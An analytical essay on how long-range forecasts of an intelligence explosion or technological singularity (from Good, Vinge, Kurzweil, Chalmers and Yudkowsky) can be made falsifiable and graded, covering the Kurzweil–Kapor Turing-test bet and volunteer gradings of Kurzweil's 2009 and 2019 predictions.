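# Testing long-range forecasts of an intelligence explosion against measured technological progress

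## What the forecast says and the argument behind it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design ever better machines and quickly surpass human intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good published the idea in 1965, and people have been predicting dates for it ever since. A related and better-known idea is the singularity, the point at which technological change becomes too fast for people to follow. Economists use "singularity" more narrowly to mean a sharp and lasting acceleration of economic growth.

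The word "singularity" is older than Good's argument and was first used about technological change, not thinking machines. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster technological change, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the word, from ordinary accelerating change to progress that literally becomes infinite, which hardly anyone believes in. Anyone checking a forecast needs to know which meaning it uses, because people often offer evidence for one meaning as if it supported another.

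### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, started from a definition. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The rest takes four steps:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine is better at designing machines than any person is.
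3. So it can improve on the machines that people design, itself included.
4. Its successors can do the same in their turn, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Hence Good's remark that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

Steps 1 and 2 follow from the definition and are hard to fault. Step 3 is also plausible, because if people could build the machine, a better designer than people should be able to improve it. The open questions are how much it would improve the machine and whether the gain would grow or shrink with each round. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no rate.

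In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make the missing quantity explicit by asking what return a machine gets when it invests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He compared this return to *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in a pile of uranium. The reaction dies down if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The first man-made critical reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled in intensity every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut it down. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. With the same *k* and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a runaway process therefore depends on the delay in each round as well as on the return.

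Yudkowsky then set out three cases. If *k* is well below 1, the result is a "fizzle": each further gain takes exponentially more effort, and reinvestment soon stops being worthwhile. If *k* is barely above 1, machines speed up the economy gradually. The argument for this case is that the world is already full of clever agents who reinvest what they discover, and its economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, so there is no obvious reason to expect machines to do anything different. If *k* is far above 1, Good was right about an intelligence explosion. The argument for this case is that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed for the step before, and that people have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves bigger or faster brains, as a machine could. The evolutionary evidence is weak (Yudkowsky's own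 footnote calls this version of it "incredibly oversimplified"), and natural selection works differently from engineering. The point about reinvestment is stronger, but it establishes only that machines have an option people lack, not how much they would gain from it.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides Good's loop into three present-day parts, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology, and chip production. Software has the shortest delay, the time it takes to train a new model, and chip production has the longest because it requires building factories. An explosion might run on software improvements alone or might need all three, and different data would be relevant in each case.

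Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", a prediction that has proved more accurate than the date he gave for the machine. He declined to make a similar guess about later machines, asking, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

### Vinge's wall across the future

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them. People can try things out in their heads first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials at far higher speed would be roughly as far beyond us as we are beyond animals, and at that point "our models must be discarded".

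Vinge allowed four routes to such minds: computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Including all four makes the forecast easier to fulfil but harder to judge, because a team of people with very good software might already count.

A claim that nobody can foresee what comes after the singularity is also hard to test, but the signs Vinge expected before it can be checked. Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster. Both could happen without a runaway, so they are weak evidence for the forecast. Unlike most forecasters, Vinge also gave a dated sign that the forecast was wrong, which is a more useful test. If the singularity was not coming, Vinge thought, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s,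 because engineers would fail to automate the design work needed to keep improving it.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil relied on trend lines. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that progress accelerates because each stage of technology supplies the tools for making the next. As a technology gets cheaper, it also attracts more money, which speeds up progress further. Each method follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off as it nears its limits, but a new method takes over and overall progress continues. Kurzweil counted five such methods in computing, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits.

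Kurzweil's model assumes that the computing power a dollar buys is proportional to what engineers know, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power. Together, these assumptions produce exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises, and the result is a "double exponential". Kurzweil printed a slower-growing solution, an exponential in the square of time, but the equations give a double exponential when solved correctly. In his data, computer speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001. The formula fitted to those data implies a doubling time of about 4.1 years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and eight months in 2045.

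Kurzweil also made claims about overall progress, which, unlike computing power per dollar, has no unit. He claimed that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. That figure depends on crediting each decade with the rate at its end, whereas smooth doubling gives about 14,800 years. CITP's *How Much Progress?*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, raised the more basic objection that it is unclear what Kurzweil means by "progress".

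In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) answered a related worry by combining fifteen lists of milestones in evolution and technology, all of which show the gaps between events shrinking. But everyone who compiled a list was looking back from the present, and recent events are easier to remember in detail.

### Three claims that need separate tests

In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Yudkowsky complained that people mash different ideas into "Singularity paste". The ideas support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, someone who extends today's computing trend to 2099 is assuming that smarter-than-human machines will not disturb the trend once they arrive. Three claims need to be tested separately.

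One claim is that technology improves exponentially, which means it grows at a constant percentage rate and every doubling takes the same amount of time. We can test this by measuring the doubling time of a specific quantity, such as computing power per dollar. The claim fails if the doubling time changes over time.

Another claim is that the rate of improvement rises. If it does, doubling times should shrink, as they do in Kurzweil's formula. A steady doubling time, even a short one, counts against this claim.

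The last is Good's, in which machines pass human intelligence and then improve themselves. Testing it would mean measuring whether machines outdo the best people at designing machines, and then whether research speeds up by more than extra people and money can explain. Past trends provide much less evidence about this. Sandberg describes a simple model in which machine ability rises in a straight line and still seems to burst through the narrow range of human ability. Neither a straight line nor an upward curve on a computing chart settles whether Good is right.

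In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows, and the formula goes to infinity at a finite date. The two quantities below both start at 1 and reach 2 after ten years.

| Year | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 18 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 4.0 | 200 |
| 20 | 4 | no finite value |

The exponential quantity doubles every ten years. The hyperbolic one doubles in ten years, then five, then two and a half, and so on, reaching infinity in year 20. Sandberg gives a growth law that covers both, in which the speed of growth is a constant times the current level raised to some power. A power of 1 gives exponential growth, and any power above 1, such as the 2 used for the hyperbolic quantity in the table, gives infinity in finite time.

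Nothing physical becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic fit is best read as a sign that something must change before the date when the curve would reach infinity. Kurzweil's double exponential lies between the two columns. Its growth rate keeps rising, but its value is finite on every date, and Kurzweil wrote that growth rates "will still be finite". His singularity is a matter of human perception, because growth becomes too fast for unaided people to follow.

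### The dates

| Author | Forecast made | Event | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not within the twentieth century |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI that passes the Turing test | By 2029 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity | 2045 |

Good wrote "more probable than not", which commits him only to a probability above one half. Vinge wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He was this precise because the writer Charles Platt had mocked AI enthusiasts for spending the past thirty years promising results within thirty years. Kurzweil has kept to his dates of 2029 and 2045. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions* quotes him calling 2029 "the consistent date I've predicted", and the publisher Penguin repeats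 the 2045 date in its description of his 2024 book.

Kurzweil's two dates are sixteen years apart, which suggests a slower transition than Vinge had in mind when he wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman machine. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the hardware calculation behind the later date, 2045. On Kurzweil's figures, the computing power the world builds each year will roughly match that of all human brains, some 10²⁶ calculations per second, in the early 2030s. By the mid-2040s it will be a billion times that, the point Kurzweil calls the singularity. AI Impacts objects that it is unclear why a billion should be the threshold, or why matching all of humanity in the 2030s would not be disruptive enough. The calculation also leaves out how long the software will take. The hardware could therefore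 be on schedule in 2045 without a singularity, or the singularity could come well before the hardware target is met.

Testing these forecasts takes four steps, in order. The first is to state the event, the date and the resolution criterion, which is the rule fixed in advance that decides whether the forecast came true. If the rule is chosen late, people can pick one that suits them. The second step is to score the forecasts whose dates have passed, which by December 2026 includes Good's date but neither of Kurzweil's. The third is to compare the forecasts still open with measured trends, checking each claim against the quantity it is about. The fourth is to raise or lower the probability of an intelligence explosion according to how well the forecast predicted the measurements compared with its rivals.

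## Stating the forecast so that it can turn out false

The forecast "an intelligence explosion will happen" has no deadline, so no amount of waiting can refute it. The philosopher Karl Popper traced this problem to the logical form of such claims. One black swan would refute "all swans are white", but no number of white swans can prove it, because the claim covers every swan there will ever be. Finding one unicorn would prove "unicorns exist", but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, a fruitless search in one place doesn't refute the claim, because there might be unicorns somewhere else. An undated forecast has the same form as the unicorn claim, with future years as the places to search. The sceptic's forecast that there will never be an intelligence explosion has the same form as the swan claim, so it is riskier in this respect, because a single intelligence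 explosion would refute it.

Pelle's forum thread *Karl Popper* (2019) reproduces in full a stranger example from Popper, the claim that somewhere there is a series of Latin couplets that summons the Devil if someone pronounces it properly at the right time and place. Popper thought this false, yet "no observation in the world can establish its falsity". In a large enough universe, the claim even becomes almost certain to be true. Forecasts with unlimited time to come true have the same problem, so a high probability for an undated event tells us very little.

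Popper did not think claims of the form "there is a unicorn" worthless, since people can sometimes make them testable later. "There is another planet" was one such claim. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers used Newton's equations to work out where an unseen planet would have to be, and they found Neptune there in 1846. Forecasters of an intelligence explosion would similarly have to say when to look for one, or under what circumstances.

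### The case for leaving out the date

Some defenders of the idea reply that the date was never the important part. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument with three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

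1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers qualified each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a loss of interest. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, but wrote that the precise values are "not too important". He thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

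This forecast has content apart from its dates. Its most important assumption is that a system's ability to design intelligent systems increases in proportion to its intelligence. Chalmers described how that could fail. A 10% gain in intelligence might yield only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, so that the total gain would never exceed about 21%. Researchers could discover such a pattern without a date to check.

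But Chalmers needed the time limit more than he acknowledged. *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries on the argument, responds to the economist Robin Hanson, who thought the conclusion too weak to matter because rising IQ scores and improving human culture would eventually get us to AI++ anyway. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored "the crucial temporal element". At three IQ points a decade, people gain 90 points in 300 years, which is far less than the difference between a mouse and a human. This is a good answer, but it works only because the forecast has a deadline, and the deadline is very generous. When another critic doubted that anyone could simulate a brain, Chalmers allowed until 2100 for simulating its cells, another century for the remaining structure and a third century for the body and surroundings. On that schedule, nobody could refute the first premise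 before about 2300.

The defeaters are a bigger problem. Chalmers avoided defining a defeater as anything that prevents a singularity, because that would make the forecast nearly empty. But in 2010 he admitted that a shortage of resources might count either as a defeater or as a sign that the ability was never there, and in the reply he listed it as a defeater. Suppose progress stops because each new generation of machines costs ten times as much as the last. A believer could call this a shortage of resources and keep the forecast, even though a sceptic about self-improvement expects exactly this outcome.

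Yudkowsky defended a different undated forecast, about the shape of growth. On timing, he said, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" He and the researcher Carl Shulman had median dates 45 years apart. He cited the roboticist Hans Moravec as a warning. In 1988 Moravec calculated how much computing power would equal a human brain and when it would arrive. Supercomputers reached that level in 2008, several years ahead of his schedule, but human-level AI did not arrive with them. Knowing the hardware trend was of little use without knowing how much hardware a mind needs, or whether hardware was the main obstacle.

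Yudkowsky proposed writing down each position as a set of curves that relate investment in thinking to what the thinking achieves. Each side would say in advance which historical facts would rule out which curves, then discard the curves that were ruled out and see what the rest predict. He expected most of the remaining curves to predict an explosion. The view that AI will reach human level and then halt, for instance, seemed to him to need an unexplained kink in the curve at that point. History can contradict a curve, so this is a real test, but it is indirect because the history comes from evolution and human researchers. Yudkowsky also thought the answer from an early model might well be "Dunno", meaning that the evidence didn't settle the question.

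The same work contains a claim better suited to testing. Yudkowsky imagined a machine as good at computer science as the mathematician John von Neumann, but that explored the subject in more depth and breadth than earlier AI designers had. He argued that if an explosion is possible at all, this machine should start one. The claim has no calendar date, but it could turn out false if somebody built the machine and no explosion followed. To test it, we would only need to know how long to wait after the machine was finished. So Yudkowsky and Chalmers are right that missing a date does not refute the mechanism, but even their forecasts need a time limit, counted from either today or some future event.

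### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest way to make the forecast falsifiable is to add a deadline, such as the end of 2045. But the forecast then combines a claim about how machines improve with a claim about how fast, and a missed deadline shows only that at least one of them is wrong. The forecaster can then keep the mechanism and move the date. Popper allowed this kind of rescue if it led to new predictions that could fail, as proposing an extra planet did for Newton's theory. He objected to Marxists who blamed the survival of capitalism on counter-revolutionaries without saying what to expect next. By that standard, a forecaster who moves a date from 2030 to 2045 should explain what went slower than expected and what this implies for, say, 2035.

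Besides a deadline, a forecast needs a threshold, so that people agree on what was predicted, and a judge to decide whether it was met. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) mention a paper that predicts an "Omega point" in 2040, and remark that one has to read it carefully to find out what would count as one. AI Impacts had a similar complaint about Kurzweil's 2045 prediction. No judge could apply Chalmers's mouse comparison either. Chalmers also pointed out that for any scale of intelligence on which the argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. One way around this is to measure a specific ability, and he suggested programming. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, describes AI driving a century of technological progress in a few years. That is easier to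 picture, but a judge would still have to decide how much progress counts as a century's worth. Precise thresholds also have a drawback, because the things people can measure exactly are rarely the things they were worried or excited about.

Forecasters can also predict earlier signs, which can be checked without waiting decades. Armstrong and Sotala note that experts judge best when they have quick feedback, which people predicting AI almost never get, and interim predictions would supply some. A sign is useful only if people with rival views expect different things. The astronomer Arthur Eddington's 1919 measurement of starlight passing the Sun was a good test because Einstein's and Newton's theories predicted that the Sun would bend the light by different amounts. Faster chips are a poor test of an intelligence explosion, since people who expect ordinary progress expect them too. It is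 also hard to demand early signs from someone who thinks the world will look normal until shortly before the explosion. Yudkowsky listed the top warning sign among the things he would like to know but did not expect to have good data on.

A forecaster can reasonably make a forecast conditional, for example on there being no nuclear war. But each condition makes the forecast safer and less informative, as Armstrong and Sotala observe about caveats in general. The forecaster should therefore list the conditions in advance and name someone to rule on them. If one of them fails, the forecast is void and counts as neither right nor wrong. For example, the forecast might be void if a treaty bans the training of large models for more than two years. It should not be void if companies give up because further research no longer pays, since whether research keeps paying is the question in dispute.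 We learn nothing from a void forecast, and a forecast with enough conditions may never produce a result.

Yudkowsky suggested leaving political obstacles out of the first analysis to avoid a circular argument he had evidently heard before. People who make it dismiss worries about an intelligence explosion because they expect regulators to stop it, then dismiss worries that regulators will fail because they think an explosion is impossible.

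Finally, the two sides can bet. WIRED's *Wanna Bet* (2002) introduced Long Bets, a public register of wagers. Its founders hoped it would show what kinds of truths are easiest to forecast and what kinds of people are most often right. The stakes count as charitable donations from the start, and each side names a charity to receive the money. The main benefit is that two people who disagree must settle on one wording. Long Bets is an inefficient way to give to charity, however. Gwern points out in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that half the growth of the invested stakes goes to the Long Now Foundation, which runs the register, on top of a $50 fee, so a donor would do better to save the money and give it later. An even-money bet also reveals little about confidence, since someone who is 51% sure can take the same side as someone who is 99% sure.

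### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager

The first entry in the register is Kurzweil's forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with people and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked a total of $20,000 on the statement that "By 2029 no computer - or "machine intelligence" - will have passed the Turing Test." The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet that it is true, and Kurzweil bet that it is false. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

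Turing did not say how long the conversation should last or how expert the judge should be. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) fills in those details. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat on a three-person committee or appoint someone to it. They choose the third member together, or the Long Now Foundation does if they cannot agree. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Each judge spends two hours chatting with each foil and two with the computer, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The foils and the computer may invent life stories, but the foils may not get help from machine intelligence.

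The computer has to pass two tests:

- At least two of the three judges must take it for a human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two foils.

If a computer does both before the end of 2029, Kurzweil wins. This deadline also settles whether "by 2029" includes that year, which the wording of the bet left unclear. Any committee member can call for an earlier attempt by paying for it, though the foundation need not run more than two before the final one. The parties can change the rules only if a rule turns out to be inconsistent, unfair, unworkable or contrary to Turing's intent.

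Even these rules leave a gap, because they require at least three trials in each session but do not specify how many the computer must pass. If a machine were so convincing that the judges could only rank the candidates at random, it would still fail the ranking test in about 44% of trials. It would succeed 92% of the time if it had to pass the ranking in at least one of three trials, but only 18% of the time if it had to pass all three. The committee can set this number when it writes the detailed procedure, and its choice could decide the bet.

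The rules have already helped keep out weak claims. In 2014 some people announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found it lacking, although accepting it would have helped his side, and he expected a long run of dubious claims before a valid one. Later evidence is much stronger. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human than Real Humans* reports that modern language models passed a version of the test when researchers told them to adopt a human character. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the psychologist Gary Marcus objected that fooling ordinary participants does not show that a model could fool a trained judge. In January 2026 the philosopher William Rapaport described people as still divided over whether language models had passed. That dispute matters less for the bet than it seems,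 because Kurzweil and Kapor agreed in advance on a particular procedure.

The procedure for settling a forecast can also produce a result that differs from the facts it is meant to establish. In September 2025, 524 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put the chance of a machine passing under the bet's terms at 85%. Two months earlier, a Manifold market, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, stood at 60%. That market pays out for Kurzweil only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won. The two groups differ in other ways, but some of the gap probably reflects the chance that a machine is good enough to pass and the foundation never makes the announcement.

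We would learn little about an intelligence explosion from either result. Ben Bergen, one of the San Diego researchers, notes that AI already answers many questions faster and more accurately than people can, so the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine seems. A machine doesn't have to be any good at designing other machines to win Kurzweil the bet, and even a brilliant designer could fail the test because it didn't sound human.

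### What a wait is worth

A deadline makes it possible to refute a forecast, but we can learn something before the deadline arrives. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 can serve as an example. The probabilities here are invented, because Vinge said only that an event outside the window would surprise him. Suppose one forecaster spreads 90% evenly over the window's 26 years and leaves 10% for later or never. A rival spreads only 20% evenly over the same years and leaves 80% for later or never.

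The forecaster assigns about 3.5 percentage points of probability to each year in the window. If the event has not happened by the end of 2026, the four remaining years have a total of 13.8 points, and "later or never" has 10. The chance that the event will still happen within the window is therefore 13.8 out of 23.8, or about 58%.

The forecaster gave a 23.8% chance that 2026 would end without the event, and the rival gave 83.1%. The rival's probability was about 3.5 times as high, so reaching the end of 2026 without the event favours the rival by about 3.5 to 1.

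| No event by the end of | Forecaster's chance for the rest of the window | Rival's chance for the rest of the window | Odds in the rival's favour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2004 | 90% | 20% | 1 to 1 |
| 2017 | 82% | 11% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 2026 | 58% | 4% | 3.5 to 1 |
| 2029 | 26% | 1% | 6 to 1 |
| 2030 | 0% | 0% | 8 to 1 |

Odds of 3.5 to 1 are evidence, though not very strong. Someone who initially found the forecaster four times as credible as the rival would still lean slightly towards the forecaster. The odds also depend on spreading the probability evenly across the window. If both people had expected the event to become steadily more likely, with 2030 getting 26 times the weight of 2005, the forecaster would still give the remaining years about 72%, and the wait would favour the rival by only 2.4 to 1. A forecaster who doesn't publish the shape of the distribution can always say afterwards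 that most of the probability was near the end.

All of this assumes that the event has not happened, which depends on how the event is defined. Vinge predicted "greater-than-human intelligence". A judge who applies Good's definition, under which the machine must far surpass people at every intellectual activity, would have to say that it has not arrived, but one who accepts machines that beat people at many hard intellectual tasks could say that it has. Suppose the second judge dates the event to 2026. The forecaster gave that year a probability of 3.5% and the rival gave it 0.8%, so the evidence would then favour the forecaster by 4.5 to 1. Changing the definition would shift the odds by a factor of nearly 16, far more than 22 years of waiting did.

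People who refuse to give dates can also learn from waiting if they count attempts instead of years. Yudkowsky observed that AI projects keep reaching new combinations of cleverness and computing power, and that none had yet set off an explosion. He applied Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next attempt a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of success after *n* failures. The next advance therefore probably won't set off an explosion, but the chance that at least one advance over several decades will do so is much higher. These estimates depend on what counts as an attempt, which is difficult to decide.

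### Whether the dates keep receding

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave some kind of date. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the author gave a range. The results are only as reliable as his judgements, since some authors were predicting something short of human-level AI and others something beyond it.

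The predictions partly support the joke that AI is always 20 years away. Of the 95 predictions, 34, or more than a third, put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. This is consistent with each generation of forecasters moving the date later, but it doesn't prove that individuals did so, because the study compared predictions made at different times and did not track whether people changed their minds.

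The study's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that a spreadsheet column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority had been used as a record of whether the predictor was an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec, among others, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions by type of author. Predictions that put AI 10 to 25 years ahead made up 54% of those from researchers working on human-level AI, 47% of those from futurists, 27% of those from other AI researchers and 13% of those from everyone else. The predictions do cluster in that range, but most strongly among people who specialised in the subject.

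A forecaster can keep moving the predicted date back in good faith. Someone who thinks the event has a 3.4% chance of happening each year should consistently say that it has about an even chance of happening within the next twenty years. But after sixty years without the event, they must admit that this outcome had only a one in eight chance on their view, and that a forecast of a longer wait has become more credible relative to theirs. The problem is a forecaster who keeps saying twenty years without counting the years already passed as evidence against the forecast.

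One theory is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* named this the Maes–Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and found that the dates matched the years in which the predictors would turn seventy. If AI predictions followed the same pattern, they would cluster around the end of each predictor's expected lifespan. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate a life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 fell within five years of it. If the theory were right, older people would also predict shorter waits. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* tested this on a later version of the data and found almost no correlation (−0.017) between age and predicted waiting time.

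So the theory probably fails for human-level AI. AI Impacts adds that human-level AI may be the wrong event to check, since it would not save anyone's life by itself. Wishful thinking might influence predictions of mind copying or the singularity more, because people associate those with escaping death. Maes's figures would be the obvious data to check, but according to Kelly nobody kept them.

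## Grading dated predictions after their dates have passed

In 1999 Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in the present tense. Two of those years have passed, which leaves well over two hundred predictions to check. Kurzweil checked the ones for 2009 himself and found 86% of them right. One group of volunteers put the figure at 42% and another at 30%. Everyone involved had lived through 2009, so they probably disagreed more about what the predictions meant than about what had happened.

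### How to run a grading

A sensible procedure, which the organisers should settle before they see any results, has six steps:

1. Split the text into single claims, each of which could be right while the others are wrong.
2. Fix a scale, and decide how to treat near misses and vague words such as "common".
3. Recruit several judges with nothing to gain from the answer.
4. Give each judge the claims in a different random order. Volunteers often stop early, and if they all started in the same place, the last claims would get very few verdicts.
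5. Measure how much the judges disagree about each claim.
6. Report the share of claims that judges could not decide. If they drop these claims, a forecaster with 40 hits, 20 misses and 40 undecidable claims will seem to be right two-thirds of the time.

Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, took most of these steps with the 2009 predictions. He had first graded ten of them himself and found five more or less true, four more or less false and one impossible to classify. To avoid relying on a single judge, he then split Kurzweil's text into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on the forum Less Wrong and on Reddit's futurology page. Eighteen people offered to help, and nine of them submitted grades. Each took the statements in a separate random order and marked them true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or said they could not decide. One volunteer, Olivia Schaefer, graded all 172.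 The random order mattered because most of the others graded fewer than half.

### The predictions for 2009

Kurzweil has graded his own predictions at least twice. After the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that looked wrong, Kurzweil replied that this was unfair because he had made 108. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), he called 89 entirely correct, 13 "essentially correct", 3 partially correct, 2 about ten years off and 1 just wrong. Counting the first two groups as correct, his score was 102 out of 108, or 94%. A few months later, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions in the same book and called 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. Counted the same way, his score was 127 out of 147, or 86%.

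Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it would probably come true within a couple of years. He defended this standard with a hypothetical outcome of his bet with Kapor, in which a machine fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor would win the money, but Kurzweil thought his own vision would still be essentially correct, because his critics had put such things decades or centuries away. That is a fair answer to someone who said a machine would never pass, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know when one will. Kurzweil himself says that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong.

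Kurzweil's generosity about dates explains little of the gap between his grades and the volunteers'. If the 12 late predictions were not counted as correct, his score for himself would still be 78%. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, 42% of the volunteers' verdicts were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A separate panel, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, graded more harshly. The table also includes the later grading of the 2019 predictions.

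| Predictions for | Judges | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The two panels for 2009 graded the same predictions, and their results differ by 12 percentage points. A gap of that size between two forecasters would therefore mean little if different people had graded their predictions.

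The volunteers may have graded Kurzweil's predictions too harshly. A reader commenting on Armstrong's results suggested that they might not know how far the newest technology had spread, and proposed showing them Kurzweil's reasons to see whether they changed their grades. That would be a good experiment because it would separate ignorance of the facts from disagreement about the wording of the predictions. Kurzweil, who had a reputation to protect, could also be wrong about how widespread a technology was, as the same reader noted.

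### The predictions for 2019

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019. Of the 46 people who signed up, 34 returned a total of 3,078 grades, and 24 of those 34 graded every statement. The judges had to grade the statements against conditions in 2019 and ignore the pandemic, which had just made remote classes and meetings normal for reasons Kurzweil had not foreseen.

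Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the grades as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% cannot decide, 15% weakly false and 52% false, which total 101% because of rounding. Kurzweil did worse at twenty years than he had at ten, and other forecasters show the same pattern. Fye (2013) tested nine features of technology forecasts and found that only two had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate, as were those made with quantitative methods.

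The 12% is a share of verdicts, though people sometimes misread it as a share of predictions. If we average the judges' scores for each statement and round to the nearest grade, only 3 of the 105 statements (3%) are graded "true", while 32 are graded "false". Averaging makes both extremes rarer. For example, a statement that 80% of judges call true and 20% call false averages 1.8 on the scale from 1 to 5, which rounds to "weakly true". Both figures are correct, but the 12% measures how often a typical judge sided with Kurzweil, while the 3% measures how often nearly all of them did.

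The judges agreed unanimously on only five statements, all about virtual reality or artificial touch, and called all five false. Kurzweil had expected phone calls with three-dimensional images so good that people could not tell whether someone was really in the room, and simulated touch that many would prefer to the real thing. His highest-scoring prediction was that there would still be a human underclass. He scored almost as high with a more impressive prediction, that people would protect their privacy with near-unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did.

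Kurzweil also seems to have done better on software than on hardware or biology. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noted that carbon nanotube chips were still far off in 2020, while speech recognition and translation apps had recently become useful. The commenter doubted that anyone could have predicted those apps in 1999 just by extending trends in the methods then in use. This is one person's impression, since nobody sorted the 105 statements by field before grading them.

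### How wording decides the grade

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and later marked this prediction correct. His evidence included iPods that runners wore on their sleeves, health monitors woven into underwear, and a travel jacket with 18 pockets. On this reading, a music player is a personal computer, and carrying it in a pocket counts as embedding it in clothing. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He got close to a dozen by counting the printer on a person's desk, and added that multicore chips would soon take the total past twelve. A judge who thinks of a computer as something like a laptop would call both predictions false.

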